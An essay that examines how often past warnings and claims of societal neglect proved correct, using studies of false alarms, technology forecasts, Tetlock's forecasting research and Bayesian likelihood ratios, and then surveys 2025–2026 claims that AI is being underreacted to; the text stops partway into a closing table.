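Only four of the 88 cases passed:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return.
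- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow companies to kill germs in food with radiation.

About a third of the 88 cases were real risks. For example, a federal assessment in 1996 found that acid rain had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests at high altitude, though critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests. Scientists had not settled the question in another third. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, or cases where the critic had considered only one of several possible harms.

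Hansen and Tickner's findings are strong evidence that critics put real and unresolved risks on their lists of false alarms. The findings are not evidence of how often warnings are true, because a warning counted as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted on it. For example, many parents stopped vaccinating their children after a small 1998 study suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism. Large studies found no link, so the warning was false by any ordinary standard. But no government withdrew the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner filed the case under "unregulated alarms".

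Some of their other decisions are debatable. They rejected the claim that Americans had overreacted to nuclear power, partly because high costs had also discouraged companies from building reactors. Someone who blames safety rules for much of the cost would have classified the case differently.

Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with missed warnings. Their numbers can't support this, because critics selected the false alarms and the editors of the agency's earlier volume selected only missed warnings. The editors asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution and received no suitable ones, but this doesn't show how often false alarms occur.

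Acting on a warning can be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918–19, and one of them died. As far as experts knew, every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the 1957 pandemic had cost the United States about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented a loss of that size, a pandemic probability of about 2% was enough to justify the spending.

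That calculation leaves out the people the programme harmed, including some who died. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the disease spread, which would have avoided most of that harm. Officials thought distributing the stored vaccine would take too long. They vaccinated 40 million people before stopping the programme, and the expected epidemic did not occur.

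### Warnings that someone listed before the verdict

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University produced the count closest to a base rate for warnings. He checked whether later evidence had confirmed the warning in each of 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971. Eighteen warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources.

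Mazur used the cases that Edward Lawless had listed in a 1977 book. Scientists had yet to settle many of them at the time, so Lawless could not have selected them by their outcomes. This is the main reason to trust Mazur's figure more than a count of famous examples.

With only 31 cases, the observed 58% is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%. Giving each case a single verdict can also hide a mixed result. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT, for instance, covered both cancer in people and harm to wildlife, and she could have been right about one and wrong about the other.

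Lawless listed public controversies, so these warnings had all received attention. Mazur's 58% is therefore an estimate of how often the danger is real, the first of the five questions, among warnings that people noticed. Unnoticed warnings could be true more or less often.

Mazur judged 13 of 31 warnings mistaken. Hansen and Tickner, who used his book as one of their main sources, found four genuine false alarms among 88 cases. Much of the gap probably arises because they counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and there was strong evidence of safety.

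### Scores for acting early

For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher, Rick Korzekwa, spent about 30 minutes on each of 20 historical cases, looking for people who had prepared for a severe problem long in advance with little chance to learn from mistakes. He scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. The scores are not a ranking of correct warnings, because the number of years in advance had a weight of 20 out of 44 and the lack of feedback had a weight of 10, together about two thirds of the total.

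| Case | Score |
|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, for comparison | 7.24 |
| Early warning about antibiotic resistance | 7.11 |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 |
| Y2K | 5.76 |
| Preparations for a religious apocalypse | 4.88 |
| Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol | 3.74 |

The seven criteria do not include whether the warning was right. Patterson, an American geochemist, was right that leaded petrol was contaminating the environment, yet he scored lower than people who prepared for a religious apocalypse. Lead was already a problem when he acted, and the remedy was straightforward, so AI Impacts learned little from his work about preparing for something new. Ehrlich scored slightly higher than the people who repaired computers for Y2K, although the famines he predicted did not come and the computer faults were real.

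No case scored higher than Szilard's, but the estimates are too rough for this to mean much. More than half of the cases had an upper estimate above his 7.24. The researcher also found cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a reward for good leads. These methods favour stories that people already tell.

### One hundred forecasts for the year 2000

Forecasts are easier to count than warnings, because some forecasters publish long lists. In 1967 Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower,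 which he counted as accurate.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. A prediction that might still come true scored 3, so under Albright's method a claim that was right but early counts as a failure.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of their 100 forecasts. That is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even bets, "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1:5 and 5:1 correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they must have thought that each of the first 100 had a better than 83% chance. Only about half as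 many came true as that implies.

It is harder to say whether 45% is a good score because, as Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were. A forecaster can get a near-perfect score by avoiding surprising predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his resolved bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. His record shows good judgement about which bets to accept, but someone using his method in 1990 would not have predicted the internet.

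### Three science-fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics replied that nobody can foresee such things. He commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score past predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and his own argument gave him a stake in the result. He wanted to test forecasters who were not famous for having been right, and readers knew these three mainly for their stories.

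Arb collected 475 files covering about a third of the three men's essays, non-fiction books and interviews, leaving out their fiction. It extracted every prediction it could find that involved technology and scored each as right, wrong, or ambiguous/near miss. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. The last column, calculated from his figures, counts every ambiguous prediction or near miss as wrong.

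| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right, leaving out the ambiguous | Share right, counting them as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use telephone screens to read documents. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Excluding ambiguous predictions, Clarke got 14 of the 24 that the scorers considered difficult right, Asimov 10 of 21 and Heinlein 1 of 17.

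Karnofsky calls the three writers' collective record "mediocre" but far from hopeless. Leech (2022) reaches much the same verdict in Arb's own report, *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*. That seems fair for their predictions of what machines would be able to do, about 51% of which were right. But only 35% of their predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture were right. Forecasters of the internet also did better on equipment than on social effects. Claims that society is ignoring a transition are usually about social effects, so the lower figure is more relevant.

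The figures are weak evidence about timing because most of the predictions had no clear date. For those, Arb usually used the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

### What Karnofsky and Luu disagree about

The software engineer Dan Luu found much worse results for a different group, drawn from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. By his count, Ray Kurzweil was right 7% of the time, Michio Kaku 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others made predictions too vague or too distant to score. The two sets of results are compatible, since Luu accepts that the three science-fiction writers did better than these futurists even on a stricter count, though he thinks Karnofsky repeatedly overstates how well they did.

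People disagree about how to count near misses. Karnofsky's percentages exclude them, along with ambiguous predictions, while Luu thinks a near miss is a miss. Arb put near misses and ambiguous predictions in one category, so we can't apply Luu's rule exactly using the published totals. The figure under Luu's rule lies between the last two columns of the table.

Arb and Luu also disagree about what counts as a prediction. Arb marked a statement that something "may well" happen as right, but Luu would not score it because nothing could have proved it wrong. Luu also declines to score statements that an existing trend will become somewhat more important. Including such statements raises the hit rate, most of all for the vaguest writers.

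Kurzweil's accuracy is disputed, and estimates of it depend heavily on how they are calculated. One of his business partners counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct or essentially correct, an accuracy of 86%. Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to rate 105 predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2019, from 1 for true to 5 for false. Karnofsky used the share of all votes that were "true", which was 12%. Luu averaged the votes on each prediction and found that three of the 105, or 3%, rounded to "true".

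Both methods have problems. If four people rate a prediction 1, 1, 3 and 5, pooling counts half of the votes as "true", although the average is 2.5. Pooling also gives more weight to the predictions that more volunteers chose to rate. With averaging, one hostile rater can stop a prediction from counting as true when three others agree that it was, because ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5 average 2. The median, which is 1 in that example, would be less sensitive to a single rater.

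Luu is right on the central point. A scorer who forgives vague wording or a missed deadline ignores the parts of a claim about societal neglect that would justify acting on it now. More generous scoring is useful for other purposes, such as deciding whether someone's general picture of the future is worth reading. Karnofsky could also reply that high stakes can justify acting on a claim even if it is no more likely to be right than Heinlein's predictions were, but the same argument would justify acting on claims with much lower hit rates.

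Luu acknowledges that his comparison group has a selection problem. He chose his examples of good forecasters, including Gates and other Microsoft executives, from memory after every futurist on the Wikipedia list had done badly.

### Recent counts

The newest counts mostly cover short-term AI forecasts. The State of AI Report (2026) lists 31 of 59 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2024 as correct. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that forecasts for 2025 mostly overestimated progress, though people who expect rapid progress are more likely to make notable short-term forecasts.

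Language models have made it much cheaper to score old predictions. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) describes reading old discussions on Hacker News, a technology forum, in December 2025 and noticing that a model could grade them better than he could. He had ChatGPT 5.1 compare every front-page discussion from December 2015 with what happened later. Grading the 930 discussions cost about $60, or 6 or 7 cents each (Karpathy, 2025, *HN Time Capsule*). Because he included every front page for a month, he could not favour the discussions in which someone had been right.

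The grades also need checking. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave older models a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had already found and scored 14 predictions. One model matched 10 of them and gave the same score to 7. Another found between 6 and 17 predictions when he repeated the test. Newer models are probably more consistent, but the experiment shows that even the number of predictions found in a text depends on who counts them.

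### The nearest thing to a count of neglect claims

No published count appears to look specifically at claims that something is being neglected. Conservation scientists have come closest with horizon scanning, a systematic search for threats and opportunities that a field has not yet recognised. A group of them has published a list of 15 issues every year since 2009. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014* describes its choices as "insufficiently known by the conservation community".

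In *Emerging threats and opportunities to managed bee species in European agricultural systems*, experts scored each issue from 1 (well known and unlikely to have much effect) to 100 (poorly known and likely to have a large effect). This scoring method also resembles a claim of neglect, because an issue had to be both important and overlooked to get a high score.

In *Ten years on* (2019), Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues reassessed the 15 issues from the first scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had apparently become prominent and had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged. Almost three quarters of the issues therefore had at least a moderate effect.

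These are good results, and the scientists published the list before anyone knew the outcomes. But they said only that the issues might have significant effects on conservation, which is a much weaker claim than saying that something will transform society. Some of the people who made the list also judged it. Their verdicts combine attention with effects, which can differ. Synthetic meat, for example, was much discussed in 2019, before any company had sold meat grown from cells to the public. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* slightly overstates the result by saying that the five have become "major global issues".

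### How to build a proper count

A research team could build a sample of neglect claims from digitised newspapers, magazines and parliamentary debates. It would choose weeks at random from a period such as 1900 to 2000, and collect every statement that predicts a transformation and complains that people are ignoring it. The team should decide whether a statement qualifies by its wording alone. Readers who know how history turned out will find the predictions that came true more easily, and so will language models, so at least two people should check a random part of the source material for claims that the first search missed.

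The team should also collect forecasts from the same weeks that were made without a complaint of neglect. Comparing the two groups would show whether claims that come with this complaint are true more or less often than other forecasts. No existing count can show this.

To keep hindsight out of the scoring, one group of researchers would see only the claim and its date, and would decide what evidence should count for or against it and by when. A second group would then look up what happened and score each of the five questions separately, using polls, news coverage and budgets from the time to answer the fourth. The team would put claims that were right but early in their own category, and would publish the hit rate with and without vague claims. The fifth question would often remain unresolved, as it partly does for Y2K.

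A sample of 400 claims would be large enough to be useful. If 10% of them were correct, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a sample of 100. The share of correct claims would probably be well below Mazur's 58%, because the warnings he studied only had to concern a real danger, while a neglect claim must also meet four other conditions.

Even this sample would leave out claims that no editor printed, and those may have been the most neglected. Another approach is to record claims now and check them later. Lawless published his list in 1977 without knowing how many of the warnings were true, and Mazur published his verdicts 27 years later.

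## Which signs distinguished the correct claims from the mistaken ones

Someone who hears a new claim of neglect cannot wait decades for a proper count of how such claims turn out, so they may ask what the correct claims of the past had in common. The table compares the ten cases on five possible signs. Where several people made claims about the same development, the verdict applies only to the person named.

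| Claim and verdict | Did others reproduce the effect? | Was a measured trend already growing? | Did it give a date and an outcome that could fail? | Did informed doubters change their minds? | Did it depend on people failing to adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1939 (Szilard): correct | Yes | No, it was a new discovery | Outcome, but no date | Yes | No |
| Cold fusion, 1989 (Pons and Fleischmann): mistaken | No | No | Outcome, but no date | No | No |
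| Automation, 1964 (the Triple Revolution signers): mistaken | The machines, but not the mass unemployment | Productivity yes, unemployment no | Yes, roughly | No | Yes |
| The internet, 1995 (Gates): correct | Yes | Yes | Yes | Some, including Gates | No |
| The Industrial Revolution, 1845 (Engels): correct about its importance | Yes | Yes | Only for the social revolution, which did not come | Slowly | No |
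| Electric power inside factories, 1891 (Spaulding): correct | Yes, but later | Yes, from almost nothing | No date | Over decades | No |
| The atomic bomb, 1945 (Cousins): unresolved | Yes | No | No date | Few people doubted the danger | Yes |
| Covid-19, January 2020 (Borio and Gottlieb): correct | Yes | Yes | No exact date, but testable within weeks | Yes | Partly |
| Y2K, 1993 (de Jager): correct for essential systems | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
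| Famine, 1968 (Ehrlich): mistaken | No | Population yes, famine no | Yes | No | Yes |

Five of these claims were correct, three were mistaken, and two are harder to classify. De Jager was right about the faults, but the general collapse that others expected did not happen. Nobody can yet say whether Cousins was right that humanity can survive only under a world government.

### How the five signs performed

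The sign that best distinguished correct claims from mistaken ones was independent reproduction of the claimed effect, not just of the technology behind it. Anyone in 1964 could watch a computer run a machine tool, but no one had shown that such machines caused lasting mass unemployment in any country. Ehrlich could cite many censuses to show that the population was growing, but they were not evidence that famine would follow.

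Reproduction often comes too late to help people judge a claim. Szilard's claim would have failed this test for five years before passing it. A factory owner in 1891 could not have relied on it either, because the largest gains from electric power appeared only as other owners converted. A lack of reproduction is therefore weak evidence against a claim until many people have tried, as they had with cold fusion by the summer of 1989.

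Four of the five correct claims concerned something that was already growing. So did two of the mistaken ones, since world population and American output per hour were both rising quickly. But these were the supposed causes of the predicted harms, and the harms themselves were not growing. The world death rate was falling, and American unemployment was lower in 1964 than in 1961.

A stricter test would therefore be whether the predicted thing is itself growing, as Covid-19 infections were in January 2020. This version separates correct claims from mistaken ones better, but tightening a test after seeing which cases it gets wrong is suspicious. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a classic psychology paper, found that telling people how an event turned out made that outcome seem likelier to them and changed which facts they considered relevant. Anyone filling in the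 table today has the same problem, because they already know how the cases turned out.

Giving a date and a testable outcome hardly distinguished the correct claims from the mistaken ones. Ehrlich named the decade and the number of deaths but was wrong, while Spaulding was right without giving a date. Adding a date cannot make a claim more likely to be true, because famine in the 1970s is a narrower prediction than famine at some time. It does let people find out sooner whether the claim still deserves attention.

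Moving the target after a prediction fails is not a reliable sign that a claim is mistaken. Ehrlich, who was mistaken, did this with his dates, but Szilard also moved from one element to the next for years and was right to keep looking.

Whether doubters change their minds is a better sign, both in the laboratory, as with fission and cold fusion, and outside it. Investors changed their minds about Covid-19 within weeks. The 1966 commission on automation studied the evidence for over a year and still rejected the signers' forecast.

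Sceptics changing their minds can be a misleading sign in the short run. A reader who checked on cold fusion during the few days when Georgia Tech stood by its report of detecting neutrons would have thought the sceptics were coming to accept it. The sign also fails for slow changes, because doubters may die before there is enough evidence to persuade them. When Malthus died in 1834, there was still little in the wage figures to change his mind.

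Claims that depended on people failing to adapt tended to be wrong. Ehrlich's prediction of famines assumed that farmers and governments would go on much as before, although they had every reason to change. Claims about the internet and electric power, by contrast, depended on people changing what they did. With claims of this kind, the predicted change is more likely to come late than not at all.

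Covid-19 is the important exception. People adapted within weeks, but that was too slow because deaths were doubling every few days. By contrast, computer departments had years of notice about Y2K. The important sign is therefore whether the harm can grow faster than people can respond, which it is often possible to estimate in advance.

### Signs that appeared in both groups

Ridicule does little to distinguish correct claims from mistaken ones. An army colonel mocked the physicists in 1939, who were right, and the press made fun of the Triple Revolution signers in 1964, who were wrong.

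Experts also rejected claims in both groups, but their reasons can be informative. Rutherford's arithmetic was about protons, while Szilard's plan used neutrons. Preece's calculation was about circuits that Edison did not use. In 1989, however, the physicists' objection about missing neutrons applied directly to the cold fusion experiment in Utah. An outsider who cannot judge the physics can sometimes still check whether an objection applies to what was proposed.

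Nearly everyone in the table who gave a warning said it was urgent. Borio and Gottlieb put "Act Now" in their headline in January 2020, and the 1964 signers wanted radical measures within the decade. Most of the people who gave warnings were probably also sincere. Ehrlich bet money on his view of resources, and Ross Anderson bought a country house with a well partly because he feared Y2K.

A financial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not show a claim is false. Edison was raising money for his lamp when he announced it, and Gates ran a software company. Y2K consultants charged for repairs, some essential and some wasteful. Thomas Watson of IBM sold computers and sat on the commission that correctly said computers would not end work.

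### How much a sign should change an estimate

The *likelihood ratio* measures how useful a sign is. It is the share of true claims that have the sign divided by the share of false claims that have it. Doctors use the same measure for medical tests, and *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* explains that a result with a ratio close to 1 barely changes the likelihood of disease. To use it, multiply the odds before seeing the sign by the ratio:

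new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 10% of neglect claims are true, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a sign appears with 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, its ratio is 6. The new odds are 6 to 9, which is a probability of 6 ÷ 15, or 40%. Now suppose the claim also has a second, independent sign, which appears with 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Its ratio is 3, so the odds become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, and the probability is 67%. Counting 1,000 imaginary claims gives the same answers:

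| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Claims with the first sign | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| Claims with both signs | 36 | 18 | 67% |

A missing sign is also evidence. In this example, 40 true claims and 810 false ones lack the first sign, so a claim without it has about a 5% chance of being true.

Ridicule can be slight evidence against a claim even if most true claims were ridiculed, so saying that the experts laughed at Szilard too does not support a claim. By the same arithmetic, if people ridicule 70% of true claims and 90% of false ones, ridicule has a ratio of about 0.8 and lowers a claim's probability from 10% to about 8%.

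### Related signs

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent among the true claims and also among the false ones, meaning that within each group, having one sign does not make the other more likely. Multiplying is still correct if two signs are related across all claims only because both are more common among true claims.

Independent reproduction and converted doubters don't meet this requirement, because doubters usually change their minds when they hear that someone has reproduced the effect. In the extreme case, every claim with the first sign also has the second. Checking for the second sign then rules out none of the 60 true and 90 false claims, so the probability that a claim is true stays at 40%. Multiplying the two ratios would wrongly give 67%.

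The overlap is usually only partial. Suppose that among claims with the first sign, 90% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones also have the second. That leaves 54 true claims and 72 false ones, so 43% of the claims with both signs are true. The second sign has a ratio of 3 on its own but only about 1.1 among claims with the first, so the odds should be multiplied by 1.1 rather than 3.

Medical statisticians face the same problem with pairs of tests. According to *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, two tests can reasonably be treated as independent only if they rest on different biology, such as an examination for visible tissue damage and a genetic test. The chemical and electrical evidence for fission met a similar standard in January 1939. Five newspaper articles quoting the same physicist would have been closer to one piece of evidence than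 to five.

### Why ten cases cannot supply the ratios

The ratios of 6 and 3 are invented, and the table of cases cannot supply real ones. All five correct claims were reproduced and none of the three mistaken ones were, so the ratio for reproduction would be 100% divided by zero, which would make any reproduced claim certain to come true. But the automation warning could arguably count as reproduced, because the machines did work. That one change would lower the ratio to 3, and a claim that started with a 10% chance of being correct would rise only to 25%.

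More cases picked in the same way would not solve this, because famous cases tend to be unusually clear. Medical tests also look better when researchers try them on people who are plainly ill and people who are plainly healthy. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies. In that review, studies that recruited patients and healthy people separately tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone together. A typical neglect claim is obscure and ambiguous, so the signs would probably be much worse at separating correct claims from mistaken ones.

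### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

In *Warnings* (2017), Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy built a test from seven cases: Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident, mining disasters in West Virginia, the rise of ISIS, Bernard Madoff's investment fraud and the 2008 financial crisis. Both had worked for the US National Security Council and had noticed that the investigation after a disaster often turned up an expert who had predicted it. They call such people Cassandras, after the Trojan princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. Clarke told Big Think that they looked for people who had accurately predicted a disaster, so every warning in the sample was right.

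From these cases they drew 24 features in four groups:

- **The warning:** for example, whether such a thing has ever happened before, and whether it sounds outlandish.
- **The audience:** whether anyone is clearly responsible for acting, has other plans, or understands the evidence.
- **The person warning:** whether they are a recognised expert, rely on data and feel personally responsible. An off-putting personality is also on the list.
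- **The critics:** whether they dispute the data or simply dismiss the warning.

The user produces a "Cassandra Coefficient" by rating each group high, medium, low or absent (The Washington Times, 2017). Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, stresses that Clarke and Eddy meant the coefficient to guide an analyst's judgement, not to work as a formula.

Because all seven warnings were right, the cases can show only how often true warnings have each feature. A likelihood ratio also requires the rate among false warnings, which the cases don't provide. If nine in ten correct warners rely on data and so do nine in ten mistaken ones, relying on data doesn't help distinguish them. Clarke and Eddy accept that people rightly ignore most predictions of doom. But Bayesian Investor notes in *Book review* (2018) that they give little attention to failed warnings such as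 the population bomb, and complains that a book in praise of data relies mostly on anecdotes.

Many of the features also predict whether people will ignore a warning, which is separate from whether it is true. Officials tend to dismiss warnings of events that have never happened before. But most predictions of such events are wrong, so counting novelty in a warning's favour could easily make the test worse.

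Bayesian Investor applied the coefficient to the Madoff case and rated the person warning high, the audience moderate, and the warning and the critics low. He concluded that he would have given the case fairly low priority, although it was one of the seven Clarke and Eddy had used to build the test. He also doubts that the person who foresaw Citigroup's near-collapse in 2008 was special. He picks investments for a living, and says thousands of similarly competent people warn about particular companies.

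Cold fusion is another awkward case for the test, although its supporters promised a benefit rather than warning of a disaster. Clarke told Big Think that the most important part of the test is the person, a recognised expert who has never predicted a disaster before, usually runs the programme that collects the data, and sees something that colleagues miss. Fleischmann, a distinguished electrochemist, fits that description well.

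The item about critics is the most useful on the list and would have worked better at telling correct claims from mistaken ones. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke says that real Cassandras give other experts their data and ask to be proved wrong, and nobody can do it. In 1989, other scientists were able to prove the claim wrong within weeks. This item overlaps with the question of whether doubters change their minds.

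Clarke and Eddy then applied the test to seven warnings that were current in 2017. One concerned pandemic disease, and Covid-19 arrived less than three years later. They deserve some credit for including it, although specialists had been expecting a pandemic for decades. Another was the climate scientist James Hansen's warning about sea level, which Clarke told the MIT audience could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even a 6-metre rise by 2075 would require about 10 centimetres a year, some 20 times the recent rate. Their list of current warnings will be more informative than their seven historical cases, because they published it before anyone knew the outcomes.

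### Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist now at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided the selection problem by collecting forecasts before the events. He began in the mid-1980s and recruited 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting. They made about 28,000 forecasts, giving probabilities for questions such as whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, report that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a rule that predicted more of the same. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that events experts called 90% likely happened about 70% of the time.

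Accuracy depended on forecasters' style of thinking, and not significantly on their political ideology or access to secret information. Tetlock described two styles using the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs explained most events with a single theory and often called outcomes certain or impossible. Foxes, who were more accurate, combined several approaches and often used words like "however".

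Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives scores from Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, on a scale where higher is better:

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Hedgehogs | −0.025 |
| Random guessing | −0.01 |
| Foxes | 0.015 |
| Best statistical models | 0.07 |

The best foxes explained about 20% of the variation in outcomes and the worst hedgehogs less than 7%, while the best type of statistical model averaged 47%. So foxes beat hedgehogs, but on average foxes were closer to random guessing than to the best models. Hedgehogs also did worse inside their own fields than outside them.

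A much larger test gave less support to the distinction between foxes and hedgehogs. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 volunteers who made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 questions over two years. The volunteers rated themselves on a five-point scale from fox to hedgehog, and the rating did not significantly predict accuracy. Willingness to consider evidence against one's own views did predict accuracy, but the correlation was only 0.10, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in accuracy between people. A single question is a crude measure, and people may misjudge their own thinking style. Still, judging a claim by its author's thinking style looks like a weak method.

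This sign is even weaker for neglect claims, because almost everyone who makes one holds a big idea confidently. Tetlock (2007) also concedes in *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* that hedgehogs occasionally get the most far-fetched predictions right, such as civil war in Yugoslavia and the collapse of the internet bubble. But they also make many wrong predictions, including one of a global depression. Someone who listened only to foxes would avoid most false alarms but might miss the rare transformation.

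How people react to being wrong may be a more useful sign. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, cites Tetlock's calculation that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds about 59% as much as their own stated odds required, and hedgehogs 19%. If an expert's confidence in a theory should have dropped from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would have gone to about 56% and a typical hedgehog to 72%. De Jager announced in 1999 that the main Y2K problems had been dealt with, while the Ehrlichs redefined famine to include ordinary hunger. But Szilard withdrew his patent in the same month that Hahn and Strassmann split uranium, so admitting an apparent mistake doesn't guarantee being right.

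Later forecasting tournaments come closest to supplying real likelihood ratios. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) gives rough figures for superforecasters, the most accurate people in those tournaments. If superforecasters set their threshold so that they warn of half of the events that happen, they also warn of 16% of those that don't, a ratio of about 3. Ordinary forecasters who warn of half of the events that happen also warn of 31% of those that don't, a ratio of 1.6.

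The ratio of hit rate to false-alarm rate also depends on how readily someone gives a warning. Superforecasters who wanted to catch 99% of events would also have to warn of 90% of the events that did not happen, a ratio of only 1.1. A warning from someone who rarely gives one can therefore be much stronger evidence than one from an equally skilled person who warns constantly.

These ratios come from questions that resolved fairly soon and whose outcomes experts had rated between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues expect the advantage of good forecasters to shrink as events become rarer, and wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested how well their methods work on rare, extreme events. A society-wide transformation is much rarer than a change of government, so even a ratio of 3 may be too high for a superforecaster who predicts such a transformation.

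## How much attention AI receives

In American polls conducted in 2026, the share of people who seemed to care about artificial intelligence ranged from 1% to 91%, depending on the question.

### What the people making the claim say

In June 2025, Pete Buttigieg, a Democrat who was US transportation secretary until that January, published *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*. He wrote that Americans were "still profoundly underreacting" despite media attention and public interest. He meant society in general but especially politicians and policy experts, including his own party, and he complained that neither the president nor the opposition had made their AI policies clear. He expected changes to rival the Industrial Revolution in less than four years.

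The White House published an AI action plan the following month, so one of Buttigieg's complaints was soon out of date. However, he had explicitly said that people knew about AI but lacked a response to it.

The political scientist Yascha Mounk blames journalists. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* he accepts that AI is a constant topic and that every fashionable conference has a panel on it. He objects to articles from leading newspapers and broadcasters that call AI incompetent, call it mere pattern-matching, or expect it to have little effect on the economy. His most extreme example is a *New Yorker* essay by Jia Tolentino, who called AI "gross" and said she had never used ChatGPT.

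"Denialism" seems the wrong word for the third kind of article. Mounk accepts that the promised productivity gains had not appeared when he wrote, so he and the sceptical economists agree about the evidence but disagree about what comes next. An editor who publishes their articles has noticed AI but considers it less important than Mounk does, much as most people viewed automation in 1964. Mounk also writes that the Industrial Revolution was obvious at the time, which was true in Manchester but not for Malthus and Ricardo.

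Mounk gives better evidence of neglect when he writes about himself. He is convinced that AI is underhyped, if anything, but finds it hard to act on that belief. Most articles in *Persuasion*, the magazine he founded, don't mention AI, and those that do often get surprisingly little response.

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, made the best-known version of the claim in February 2026, in *Something big is happening in AI*. He asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most others thought they were overreacting. He believed AI was at the same stage of something "much, much bigger than Covid". Shumer wrote that he no longer did the technical part of his job, and that people in law, finance and medicine would have the same experience within one to five years. He thought they were unprepared because they had tried an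 early chatbot, or a free one over a year behind the paid versions.

Shumer sells AI products, and his advice was mostly about getting ahead of other people. He told readers to use the best models for an hour a day because "most people at most companies are still ignoring this", and said the advantage would disappear once everyone caught up. If he is right, readers who notice AI early gain partly because their colleagues don't. If everyone read the essay, society would not gain in the same way, although it might be better prepared.

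Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026 that the *singularity* had begun. He meant a period in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people struggle to keep up. In the lecture, which appears in his newsletter as *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he acknowledged that many of his listeners already knew AI was changing the economy and national security, but said it would bring "even more change than what we are expecting".

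Clark had been blunter in May. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone* reports that he told an audience at Oxford that many people were still in denial about AI's progress, and compared the lack of preparation to the failure to prepare for pandemics. The different audience may explain the change of tone. He described himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it, so he has a stake in how seriously others take it.

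| Speaker | Who they think is ignoring AI | What they think those people get wrong |
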